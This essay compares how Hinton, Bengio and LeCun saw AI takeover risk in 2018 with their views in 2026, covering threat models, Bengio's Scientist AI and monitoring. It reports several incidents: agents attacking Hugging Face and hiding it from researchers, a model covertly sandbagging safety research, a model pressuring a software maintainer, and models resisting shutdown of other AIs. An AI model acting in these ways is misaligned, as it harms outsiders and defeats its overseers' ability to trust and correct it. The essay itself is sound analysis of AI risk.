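Hinton gave Ford both premises of this argument. He said on page 86 that "there's no way that you can give me your connection strengths", and that they would be no use to him if you could. On pages 87–88 he said that very advanced AI would have to come from communities of systems, because a group can take in far more data than any single member. The systems would divide up the data and communicate, so that together they could learn from all of it.

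But in 2018 he thought these communities would work much like human ones. He told Ford that people know most of what they know because others extracted it from the world and then passed on the right training experiences, and that "it'll be like that with artificial intelligence too" (p. 88). He didn't mention that identical networks can skip the teaching and exchange their weights directly, a difference his later argument depends on.

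The success of large language models better explains why Hinton became alarmed than any discovery about weight sharing, since engineers were already training copies of networks in parallel when Ford interviewed him. Hinton's 2023 abstract cites GPT-4 and Gemini as examples of what pooling can do. In 2018 he could describe the method, but nobody had yet used it to build a machine that could discuss almost any subject.

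### From greater ability to loss of control

Faster sharing of knowledge implies greater ability, but people wouldn't necessarily lose control, because a machine could know more than everyone alive and still follow instructions.

In the 2023 abstract, Hinton writes that "if a digital super-intelligence ever wanted to take control", people probably couldn't stop it. He therefore says the most urgent question in AI research is how to make sure such systems never want to. He made a similar argument in Stockholm in December 2024, after he and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. In *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) said that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" and called for urgent research on how to prevent such systems from wanting to take over.

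Hinton explained in September 2026 why they might want to. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he gave *The Atlantic* the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He said a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world, and didn't mean for it to kill them.

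But Hinton said that current systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have and work out subgoals along the way, such as staying in operation. He said a much smarter system would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is essentially the argument about misaligned goals that Russell and Bostrom had given Ford. Weight sharing supports only one step of that argument, the claim that machines will become far more capable than people.

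As evidence for subgoals, Hinton cites an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' task was to work out how to exploit a software flaw, so the hacking is weak evidence that they had developed goals of their own. More worryingly, they also worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide their actions from the researchers. This supports Hinton's claim that machines can adopt deception as a means to an end, but it doesn't show that they would try to take over permanently or that they would succeed.

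Copying makes neural networks harder to control in some ways and easier in others. Destroying one computer won't destroy a network whose weights are stored elsewhere, and if one copy learns during training how to evade its monitors, all the others can acquire the same skill. But developers can also test one copy thousands of times, restore an earlier version, and correct every copy at once, none of which an employer can do with human staff. These advantages last only while developers control every copy, so a single stolen or escaped set of weights could undo them.

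### Replies to Hinton

*Mortal Computation* (2023) challenges Hinton's belief that digital computers are the better route to intelligence. It defends the kind of machine he thinks will lose, in which knowledge is tied to particular hardware and disappears when that hardware fails. Its central claim is that researchers may need to consider this approach, at least for AGI, and perhaps even abandon ordinary software that runs on any machine. It also argues that mortal computation has advantages that matter for problems such as climate change. Hinton agrees that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacturing, but he thinks being able to share weights matters more.

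If AGI did need mortal hardware, its copies couldn't pool their weights and Hinton's argument would lose its first premise. But AI's results in mathematics came from ordinary digital computers, so it is harder to believe that AGI needs mortal hardware than it was in 2023. The paper also doesn't refute the later step in his argument, because a machine tied to its hardware could still have the wrong goals.

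LeCun's objection that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate is stronger, because it concerns that later step. But Hinton's argument, like Bostrom's, doesn't depend on such a desire. The remaining disagreement is whether engineers can build capable systems that don't take control as a means to their goals, and weight sharing is irrelevant to that question.

### The odds and the timescale

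Hinton's estimate of the probability of disaster has changed less than his estimate of when it might happen. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years, slightly above the 10 percent he had given before. In September 2026 he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10 percent seemed a not unreasonable estimate, though nobody knew how to make one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reported that he had once thought such a catastrophe was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 years or less.

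The same percentage is more alarming over a shorter period. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over thirty years is about a third of a percent a year, while over ten years it is about 1 percent a year.

One recent headline doesn't fit this pattern, but it is poor evidence that Hinton has become more optimistic. In the title of an article published on October 21, 2026, Alpañés quotes him as saying "I'm not a doomer" and giving a 1 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. Six weeks earlier, Hinton had told *Newsnight* that it would be silly to say 1 percent. A month later, he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, according to Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

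Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the higher figure as "not grounded on science" and said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

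Huang is right that no experiment produced the number, and Hinton doesn't claim that one did. Hinton has also made at least one famously bad forecast, saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But Huang is wrong to say "all", and in 2018 Hinton expected too little of AI.

The bus comparison has its own weakness, because someone who refuses to board loses very little, whereas doing without advanced AI might mean giving up cures for diseases. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery accounts for that loss. But a patient can refuse an operation, while most of the people AI puts at risk have no say in whether companies build it.

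### What he wants done

Hinton's technical proposal is to make AI care about people. At a conference in August 2025, he suggested giving it something like maternal instincts, because a mother responding to her baby is a rare example of a more intelligent being influenced by a less intelligent one. He told *The Atlantic* a year later that a machine's greater intelligence might even make people safer if its main concern were their well-being. That would be the right result, but engineers still don't know how to give a network a lasting concern for people, or how to confirm that it has one. Hinton told Channel 4 News that far too little effort was going into working out how people could share the planet with a superintelligence.

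His political proposals are more specific than the ones he gave Ford. On September 16, 2026, he took part in a closed briefing for US senators and told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants the government to have independent evaluators test models, much as it requires evidence that drugs are safe. According to Ma, he thinks regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and should not aim to stop people from developing things or getting rich.

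That is hard to reconcile with some of his other positions. Like Russell, he signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and Kennedy puts him firmly among those who want to slow development. He could consistently want to steer ordinary AI and stop only superintelligence. But he also thinks AI is close to developing its own successors without human help. If he is right, regulators may have little time to distinguish ordinary AI from superintelligence.

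On October 13, 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in proposing a new international organization that would write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. This resembles what Hinton wanted for autonomous weapons in 2018. He expects countries to cooperate eventually, because none of them wants AI to replace humanity, but he doesn't know whether they will do it in time. He told *The Guardian* that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt. Controls on chemical weapons, his model in 2018, took much longer. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and governments didn't sign the treaty banning its production and stockpiling until 1993.

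## Yoshua Bengio: from "science fiction" to leading work on catastrophic risk

Yoshua Bengio was more dismissive of the danger in 2018 than Hinton was, and he has changed his work more since then. When Ford asked him about warnings that a superintelligent AI might keep improving itself and threaten humanity, Bengio called the scenario "science fiction as far as I'm concerned" (*Architects of Intelligence*, p. 33). He now directs research at a nonprofit he founded to prevent that outcome.

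### What worried him in 2018

Bengio's reason was that such scenarios were "not compatible with how we build AI right now", and he saw nothing in the foreseeable science that would change this. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, and acknowledged that things might be different in a few decades. He wouldn't guess a date for AGI, saying only that it would not come in the next few years (p. 20).

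Bengio feared that talk of distant dangers drew attention from problems governments could already address, such as weapons that kill without a human decision. He had signed a letter to KAIST, a South Korean university that seemed to be moving towards research on these weapons, and KAIST had replied that it would avoid them (p. 31). He said it was wrong to let machines choose whom to kill or which prisoners to release, because they had no moral understanding.

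He also worried about biased data and about advertising. Canadians restrict advertising to children because children are easy to manipulate, but Bengio said adults must be vulnerable too, or advertising wouldn't work (p. 32). He thought AI would make this manipulation more precise and endanger democracy. He said governments could also use existing face recognition to build a "Big Brother society" within a few years (p. 34).

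Bengio did not trust companies to regulate themselves, because their main aim was profit (p. 34). He wanted governments to act together and every citizen to take part in the debate. He therefore wanted outside control of AI years before he came to fear human extinction. That fear later gave him a new reason to call for regulation, but he did not have to change his view of companies.

### The change in 2023

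In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,000 experts signed. They included at least two more of Ford's interviewees, Russell and Gary Marcus, but not Hinton or LeCun. The letter raised propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so the signers didn't necessarily fear extinction.

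Bengio described his fears that May in an essay, *How Rogue AIs May Arise*. He argued that brains are biological machines, so engineers can in principle match them, and that a computer able to learn as well as a person would soon know more than any person. Someone could then build a superintelligent system that pursues goals. It might harm people because a malicious person told it to, or because doing so helped it achieve some other goal. The same month he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In August he published an essay about why AI researchers, including himself, found such conclusions hard to accept.

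Bengio gave his most direct account of the change in October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter that the news site Transformer published. He writes that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He could no longer believe this after ChatGPT showed that AI was much further along than he had assumed.

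In his own interview with Ford, Russell had accused unnamed colleagues of this kind of denial, and Bengio's confession supports the accusation in at least one case. Money doesn't seem to have been Bengio's motive, since Ford noted that he was the only key figure in deep learning who had stayed entirely in universities (p. 29). The confession doesn't by itself prove that Bengio's 2018 argument was wrong.

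### Did the evidence fit his old objection?

Bengio never told Ford exactly what would change his mind. But if the scenarios were unrealistic because of how engineers built AI, evidence that they had begun to build it differently should have mattered most. ChatGPT was only partly that kind of evidence. It showed that "a few decades" was probably too long, but a chatbot's fluent answers don't show that it is trying to escape anyone's control.

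Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* explains how current training might produce goals that nobody chose. Models first learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward them for solving problems, completing tasks in the outside world and pleasing human raters. Models can also earn this reward by flattering or deceiving the raters. Bengio shares Hinton's worry about subgoals such as staying in operation.

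Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses. In an April 2026 interview for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he gave Rob Wiblin one reason to think that imitation matters as well as rewards. In experiments, some models had disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. It isn't clear how this would help a model earn rewards, but a model might learn it by imitating people, who often protect their own kind.

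So his objection was reasonable for most products of 2018 but wrong about what followed. He had less excuse than most for missing this, because he told Ford that the projects likely to matter most in the long run were those in which agents learn by acting in virtual worlds, and he named DeepMind and OpenAI among the groups doing this (p. 19). By about 2023 he was showing a room of specialists a slide that read "Reinforcement learning is evil."

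### Chairing the international report

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, and Bengio was commissioned to lead a report on the science of advanced AI and its risks. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who interviewed him soon afterwards, called the report the first significant attempt of its kind. The project became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, with about 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries. A second edition followed in February 2026.

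The report summarizes evidence and doesn't recommend particular policies, so Bengio had to present views he disagreed with. The 2025 edition acknowledged that experts differed greatly over how likely people were to lose control of AI. It also covered fraud, bias and privacy, which he had wanted people to focus on in 2018. He told Lovely that the choice between present harms and existential risks was a false one, in effect withdrawing his old complaint that one distracted from the other.

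### An AI that predicts but doesn't want anything

Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. In *Introducing LawZero*, he writes that AI research, especially his own, had long taken human intelligence as its model, including people's capacity to act on goals. He now questioned whether that was wise. His alternative, "Scientist AI", would resemble a climate model, which can predict a flood without preferring that one happen. It would work in four steps:

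1. Software labels the training text. Most of it becomes a record that somebody said something. A much smaller part, such as proven theorems and scientific measurements, counts as fact.
2. A neural network learns how likely statements are to be true, and looks for underlying facts that would explain what people said. If somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, the network must also estimate the probability that the Earth is flat.
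3. A user asks a question in the format reserved for facts. The network replies with a probability that the statement is true, not with what a person would probably say.
4. Before releasing the answer, ordinary code asks the same network how much harm the answer might cause. If the risk is above a limit that people have chosen, the code withholds it.

An example shows why the labels matter. Suppose a new drug has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Its maker has a 95 percent chance of announcing that the drug is safe if it is, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. A system that predicts what the maker will write should give "safe" a probability of 87.5 percent, but a system that estimates the truth should treat the announcement as weak evidence and raise its probability that the drug is safe from 50 percent to only about 54.

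The network must also gain nothing from the effects of its answers. If developers rewarded it for accurate forecasts, it could improve its score by making the world easier to predict, and Bengio pointed out to Wiblin that killing everyone would do this. LawZero would therefore train it only to explain a fixed set of past data. Developers couldn't reward one version, or choose it over another, based on what happened after people used its answers.

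Some predictions still affect what they predict. If voters trust an AI's election forecast enough, whichever candidate it names might win because of the forecast. The network would therefore estimate the result of each possible announcement, and separate code would choose which one to make, using rules that people could inspect.

### What the safety proof proves

Even if developers never reward harmful behaviour, training might produce a dangerous network by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give an upper limit on the probability of this:

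P(dangerous network) ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible networks can be grouped by roughly how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training has favoured some networks over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If *C* is a trillion, the limit is 100 percent, which rules nothing out.

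The proof therefore matters only if both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because they consider only harms that require many mistakes to fit together. For example, if a random network had a 1 percent chance of missing the danger in each of 20 questions, and the mistakes were independent, the probability of missing all 20 would be 10⁻⁴⁰. But all of a network's answers come from the same connections, so a single wrong idea about harm could cause all 20 mistakes, and *R* could be much larger than a calculation that assumes independence would give.

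They expect *C* to be modest because training never rewards harmful consequences. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes it. The theorem also covers only hidden goals in the predictor, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around it. A network might also hold beliefs that it can't put into words, and questioning it would not reveal them.

LawZero had also not shown by mid-2026 that the full design works in practice. Wiblin suggested in April that LawZero could quickly train a rough version, and Bengio replied that this was the plan. The paper, which he and his colleagues revised in July, lists requirements for labelling the text but gives no finished method. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

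In one completed experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models they tested could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes use similar disturbances in training, a model might be able to recognize when someone is training it. This supports Bengio's distrust of tests that a model can recognize, but it isn't evidence for his alternative.

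### The main objection: people want agents

Companies want AI that does things, and a predictor only answers questions. Turning a predictor into an agent is easy, since a program can query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carry it out. But the published safety proof doesn't cover the resulting agent.

Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to judge their risks. If developers trained a separate agent, it might learn to find actions that the safety check wrongly approved. Training both parts together would let developers keep the agent away from cases where the check was unreliable. He told Wiblin that similar mathematics would give this agent similar guarantees, but the July paper leaves agents to other work.

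A related difficulty is Judea Pearl's argument that observation alone can't reveal causes. Bengio says the network could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It could also work out which new experiment would be most informative. Somebody would still have to run the experiment, and if the AI ran it, the AI would be an agent again.

80,000 Hours (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, reports that one of the critics' main complaints is that the design, even if sound, may come too late. The guarantees apply only to a network trained from scratch, and training one to match the leading models would cost billions of dollars. LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany. Bengio wanted a year or two of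 faster engineering to demonstrate the idea, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Bengio hopes to gain time by first using a rough predictor to check the actions of other companies' agents. An independent check could be useful even if it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. But he also says that a clever agent can defeat a less intelligent monitor. He thinks his monitor could be smaller than the agent because it would specialize in predicting harm. Nobody will know whether that specialization is enough until LawZero tests the monitor against a strong agent.

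### From technical safety to political power

Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control. He thought so partly because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control, so his ranking depends on his confidence in LawZero. An honest predictor wouldn't prevent a dictatorship and might help to run one. Bengio had already described AI surveillance and manipulation to Ford, but he was now considering their use with far more powerful AI.

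He wants countries to agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he also called for licences and compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train as well as to release. The training requirement is important because an AI could escape or deceive its developers before any customer used it.

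### Telling researchers to leave

Two weeks after the speech, Bengio addressed his open letter in Transformer to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He wrote that anyone who truly prioritized safety should leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had made similar speeches to the Security Council, but he didn't think they were acting as if they believed what they had said. He rejected the argument that an American company had to win the race to keep China or a less careful rival from winning it.

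Bengio admitted that there were real reasons to stay, especially employees' access to information and resources that outsiders lack. In April, Wiblin had described the reasoning that if people working on current systems could cut the risk of disaster from 50 percent to 10 percent, they would do four times as much good as a new method that eliminated the remaining 10 percent risk. If the most careful employees leave, their replacements may also test new models less thoroughly.

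Bengio replied to Wiblin that the world should pursue both approaches, since even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe was unacceptable. That reasoning justifies funding LawZero, but it also gives some people a reason to stay where they are. His better argument is that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, gives a similar reason in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), where he writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. His move also shows that researchers can leave a company and still examine its models, although outside evaluators need companies to give them access.

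Bengio's letter was partly a recruitment appeal. He wrote that LawZero lacked time and "people like you", and that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. He had warned Wiblin that people in any organization tend towards groupthink, and that wanting to feel good about their work biases them, himself included. The best protection against that bias would be for researchers outside LawZero to test its first working predictor.

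## Yann LeCun: the case against fearing a takeover

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and is the only one of the three who still isn't afraid of the technology they won it for. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

In 2018, LeCun briefly gave Ford six reasons for not fearing a takeover (*Architects of Intelligence*, pp. 135–136). The reasons are largely independent, so most of his case could still hold if one or two were wrong.

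### Testosterone

LeCun began with the "Terminator scenario", in which robots become as intelligent as people and then want to take over the world. He said the desire to take over is "not correlated with intelligence, it's correlated with testosterone", and offered American politics as evidence. The joke rests on a sound point, that engineers don't have to build a desire for power into a machine.

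But if ambition and intelligence are uncorrelated, a clever machine is just as likely to be ambitious as a stupid one. That likelihood depends on how engineers build the machine, and the usual method has changed since 2018. Language models start by imitating human writing, and Bengio suspects that they pick up human motives from it.

Ford replied with Bostrom's argument that an AI with badly chosen goals could be dangerous even without an urge to dominate. This is the best answer to LeCun's point, but LeCun attacked Bostrom's paperclip example instead of addressing the broader argument.

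LeCun has since made the point in another way. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and James Manyika (2026), another of Ford's interviewees, discuss a future in which scientists direct AI systems that are better at research than they are. LeCun says "we will still be their boss", and that it's great to work with people smarter than you. But a manager's authority rests on wages, contracts and courts. Clever employees accept that authority partly because they need those things too, whereas a machine that could copy itself to another computer might not need them.

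### Who would ask for paperclips?

LeCun found it unrealistic that people smart enough to build AGI would tell it to make as many paperclips as it could. Ford called the example cartoonish and said a superintelligence might still act in ways people couldn't comprehend. LeCun then conceded there was an issue of "objective function design", which means choosing the formula used to score how well a machine is doing.

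A sensible goal can still be dangerous if it is incomplete, as LeCun's own account of a recent incident illustrates. He told Forlini that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers run software they don't trust. If he is right, skilled engineers gave capable machines a task, and the machines pursued it by attacking an uninvolved company. That is very close to what Bostrom and Russell had warned about.

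LeCun is probably also right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, but this is a different defence from the one he gave Ford in 2018. He expected then that the machine would behave well because of its values, and people use a sandbox when they don't trust a machine's values.

### Raising a machine like a child

LeCun told Ford that Bostrom's scenarios assume engineers must write down a machine's motives in advance and get them right the first time. Evolution hardwired people's instincts to eat, breathe and reproduce, but people learn much of their behaviour and values. He saw no reason why engineers couldn't train machines to behave, as parents do with children.

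This was his best argument, and in it he anticipated what companies now do. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses in training. The new document replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why the company's models should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules only for some especially high-stakes cases. Many parents raise children in a similar way. LeCun still thinks training works, and said at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

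The comparison with children leaves out how much an upbringing depends on what the child is born with, including a brain like its parents' and a capacity for sympathy and shame. Children also grow up to be about as powerful as everybody else, so society can survive the ones who turn out badly.

Evidence from 2026 shows training both working and failing. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 percent of the graded items when they were framed as making AI more capable and about 10 percent when framed as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause.

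This result doesn't strongly support either side. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks involved things like teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The model seems to have acquired something like values, as LeCun predicted, but it acted on them covertly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

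In a July 2026 test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

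Newer Claude models attacked less, which supports LeCun's view. However, their responses more often included statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only under testing. Training can clearly make models behave well most of the time, but LeCun's argument depends on it making bad behaviour extremely rare in machines that may be cleverer than their trainers, which nobody has shown it can do.

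### Seat belts before the engine

LeCun compared worrying about AI safety in 2018 to worrying about brakes and seat belts before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine. He added that the engine was much harder to invent than brakes or seat belts.

The history of the car does little to support LeCun's argument. The United States first required seat belts in new cars in 1968, more than eighty years after Karl Benz patented his motor car. Society could survive that delay because each crash killed only a few people and everyone else could learn from it. If a machine took control permanently, people would have no chance to apply what they learned.

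LeCun can reply that the engine still doesn't exist. Knees and Holtermann (2026), in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, report that he sees no danger in today's language models because he doesn't consider them intelligent. But he had already given Ford a counterexample when he said that viruses are "extremely stupid" and kill people.

### Friction

LeCun said he "absolutely" did not believe in a fast takeoff. He thought machines had already begun helping to design their successors and that this would accelerate. But he said that technological progress follows some sort of differential equation, and that people who predict a takeoff ignore its friction terms. He argued that every physical process eventually saturates, if only because it runs out of resources.

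He didn't write the equation down. The simplest one with a limit is

d*I*/d*t* = *rI*(1 − *I*/*K*)

where *I* is the machine's capability, *r* is its growth rate without friction, and *K* is the ceiling. If the ceiling is twice human level, friction has halved the growth rate by the time the machine matches a person. If it is a hundred times human level, friction has slowed growth by only 1 percent. The fact that progress must stop somewhere is therefore no comfort unless it stops near human level, and LeCun gave Ford no reason to expect that.

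Other kinds of friction act sooner, since factories take years to build and experiments take time to run. So far these delays have kept events closer to LeCun's view than to the scenario he mocked, in which a machine goes from a rat's intelligence to an orangutan's and overtakes people a week later. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, which is a large acceleration but not an intelligence explosion.

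A slow takeoff could still end badly, because Russell's argument doesn't depend on speed. Over ten years, people might lose control by handing AI one decision after another. In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception also weakens his case, because AI research consists largely of those two activities.

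### A machine to kill the machine

LeCun's last argument again used viruses, which can kill far more intelligent people because they are specialized for it. He said that if engineers could build a general intelligence, they could probably also build a specialized one to destroy it, and the specialized one would be better at the job. He thought that every issue "has its own solution built in". Ford did not challenge this and moved on to other risks.

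LeCun is right that specialists beat generalists at their specialty. As he reminded Manyika, a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. But a general intelligence doesn't have to keep playing the specialist's game, and a person who loses to the gadget can take out its batteries. People eradicated smallpox, a virus specialized in killing them. A specialized defender also has to exist before anyone needs it and has to find every copy of its target.

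The closest thing to such a defender today is an automated monitor that watches an AI for bad behaviour, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance. A machine designed to destroy would also be dangerous, since somebody could use it against people.

### Regulating uses, not research

LeCun told Ford that he saw no point in regulating AI research at the time (p. 139). He wanted governments to regulate applications because of what they do, as with drugs and cars, rather than because they contain AI. In Seoul in 2026, he argued against slowing AI development and said that with proper safety standards it would be safer than building jet aircraft.

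The comparison with jets fits LeCun's position quite well. Aircraft makers can research what they like, but regulators must approve a design before it carries passengers. The weakness is that an experimental AI can hurt outsiders before anybody sells it. OpenAI's researchers were running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a rule covering only finished products would have applied too late.

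LeCun did worry in 2018 about economic disruption, biased data, and the concentration of power in the few companies that used AI widely (p. 137). His concern about power had grown by March 2024, when he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He objected to people who wanted to keep AI systems locked up for security reasons.

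This conflicts with Hinton's position, because publishing a model's weights spreads power but also means nobody can recall them. Openness helps if the main danger is a handful of companies controlling what everyone reads and knows, but it makes things worse if the main danger is a machine that nobody can shut down.

### Against Hinton, Bengio and Amodei

LeCun signed neither of the 2023 appeals about advanced AI. At the Munk Debate in Toronto that June, he argued against Bengio's claim that AI research posed an existential threat. He has been more even-handed about jobs. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) quotes a post in which he told people to ask economists instead of listening to Dario Amodei, "Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me". He had similarly deferred to economists in his interview with Ford.

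LeCun is harsher about Amodei, whom he called "deluded" and "crazy" in his interview with Forlini. He thinks effective altruism, a philosophical movement with many followers in AI safety, has made people inside the laboratories paranoid. Amodei denies being an adherent. Even if the movement did spread these fears, that wouldn't make them wrong, and Hinton's and Bengio's accounts of why they changed their minds don't depend on it.

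LeCun also told Axios that chief executives have a vested interest in exaggerating the power of what they sell. That is a good reason to be wary of their forecasts about AI's capabilities, but it explains their talk of extinction less well, since LeCun considers such talk the worst marketing campaign imaginable. He now has a vested interest too, in a company whose value depends on language models falling short.

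### Why he thinks language models are a dead end

According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Facebook, later renamed Meta, and told its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025 that he was leaving. One reason was his view of language models. Another may have been a reorganization that put him under a much younger manager. DoNews' *杨立昆*, a Chinese news site's page of reports about him, lists that explanation as speculation from the time. The page also includes his complaint in January 2026 that the new leadership lacked research experience.

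His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has its headquarters in Paris. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex Lebrun, who founded the health-care AI company Nabla, is chief executive. In March 2026 AMI Labs announced a seed round, or initial investment, of $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. LeCun told Knees and Holtermann that those involved called it a "coconut" round.

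In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said the industry was counting on language models to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He admits that language models surprised him. He had spent at least ten years trying to teach machines about the world by having them predict video, and he told Manyika he hadn't expected learning by prediction to succeed mainly with text.

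A language model can give a probability to every possible next fragment of text because there are perhaps 100,000 of them. But a grey picture with 64 pixels on each side and 256 shades has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits. No computer could list a probability for each, and most of the detail is unpredictable anyway.

AMI Labs is therefore working on a method called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA:

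1. A network called an encoder turns each scene into a list of numbers that leaves out details nobody could predict.
2. A second network predicts the list for a later moment. If the system is to plan, this network also takes account of a proposed action.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the predictions come true while the lists keep as much information about the scene as possible.

Without the last condition, the encoder could produce the same list for every scene, and its predictions would then always be correct but useless. LeCun compares the method to the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

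The early results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current models remained brittle. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), a study LeCun and Randall Balestriero published in October 2026 claims that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That is evidence against judging models by size alone, but a better picture of the world is still far from human-level intelligence.

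LeCun's criticism is most accurate for robots and vision, where today's models are weakest, and least accurate for work done at a computer. He said language models that generate many answers and pick the best are doing a "very primitive" form of search, but AI has since settled famous problems in mathematics.

AI can still be dangerous despite all this, since a system can break into a company's servers without being able to do everyday tasks like laying a table. AMI Labs is also trying to build what LeCun says is missing. If he is right about what that is and the lab succeeds, he could no longer say that the machines aren't intelligent enough to be dangerous.

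### Planning within guardrails

LeCun's answer for that day is a design he calls objective-driven AI. The machine uses its model of the world to predict the result of each action, and searches for a plan before it does anything. In symbols, the model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The machine then looks for the actions that make a cost *C* at the end of the plan as small as possible, on condition that

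*gᵢ*(*s*ₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i* and every step *t*

For a kitchen robot, *C* might be the number of dirty cups left on the table, and one guardrail might limit how fast its arm moves when someone is near. The robot rejects any plan that it predicts will exceed the limit, no matter how many cups the plan would clear.

This has an advantage over training alone. A language model's good behaviour is a learned tendency, and LeCun told Manyika that there is always a "long tail" of requests its training didn't cover. A guardrail applies to every plan, including plans for situations the machine has never met. He distrusts agents that lack this kind of foresight. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in Davos that January, quotes him calling agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster". That is hard to reconcile with his having "zero concerns" about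 them eight months later.

The design also brings back the problem LeCun had dismissed. In 2018 he objected that Bostrom's scenarios assumed engineers would fix a machine's motives in advance, but his own machine now needs somebody to write *C* and every *g*. A formula for "don't deceive anyone" is much harder to write than one that limits the speed of an arm, and a powerful search is good at finding plans that satisfy a formula but defeat its purpose.

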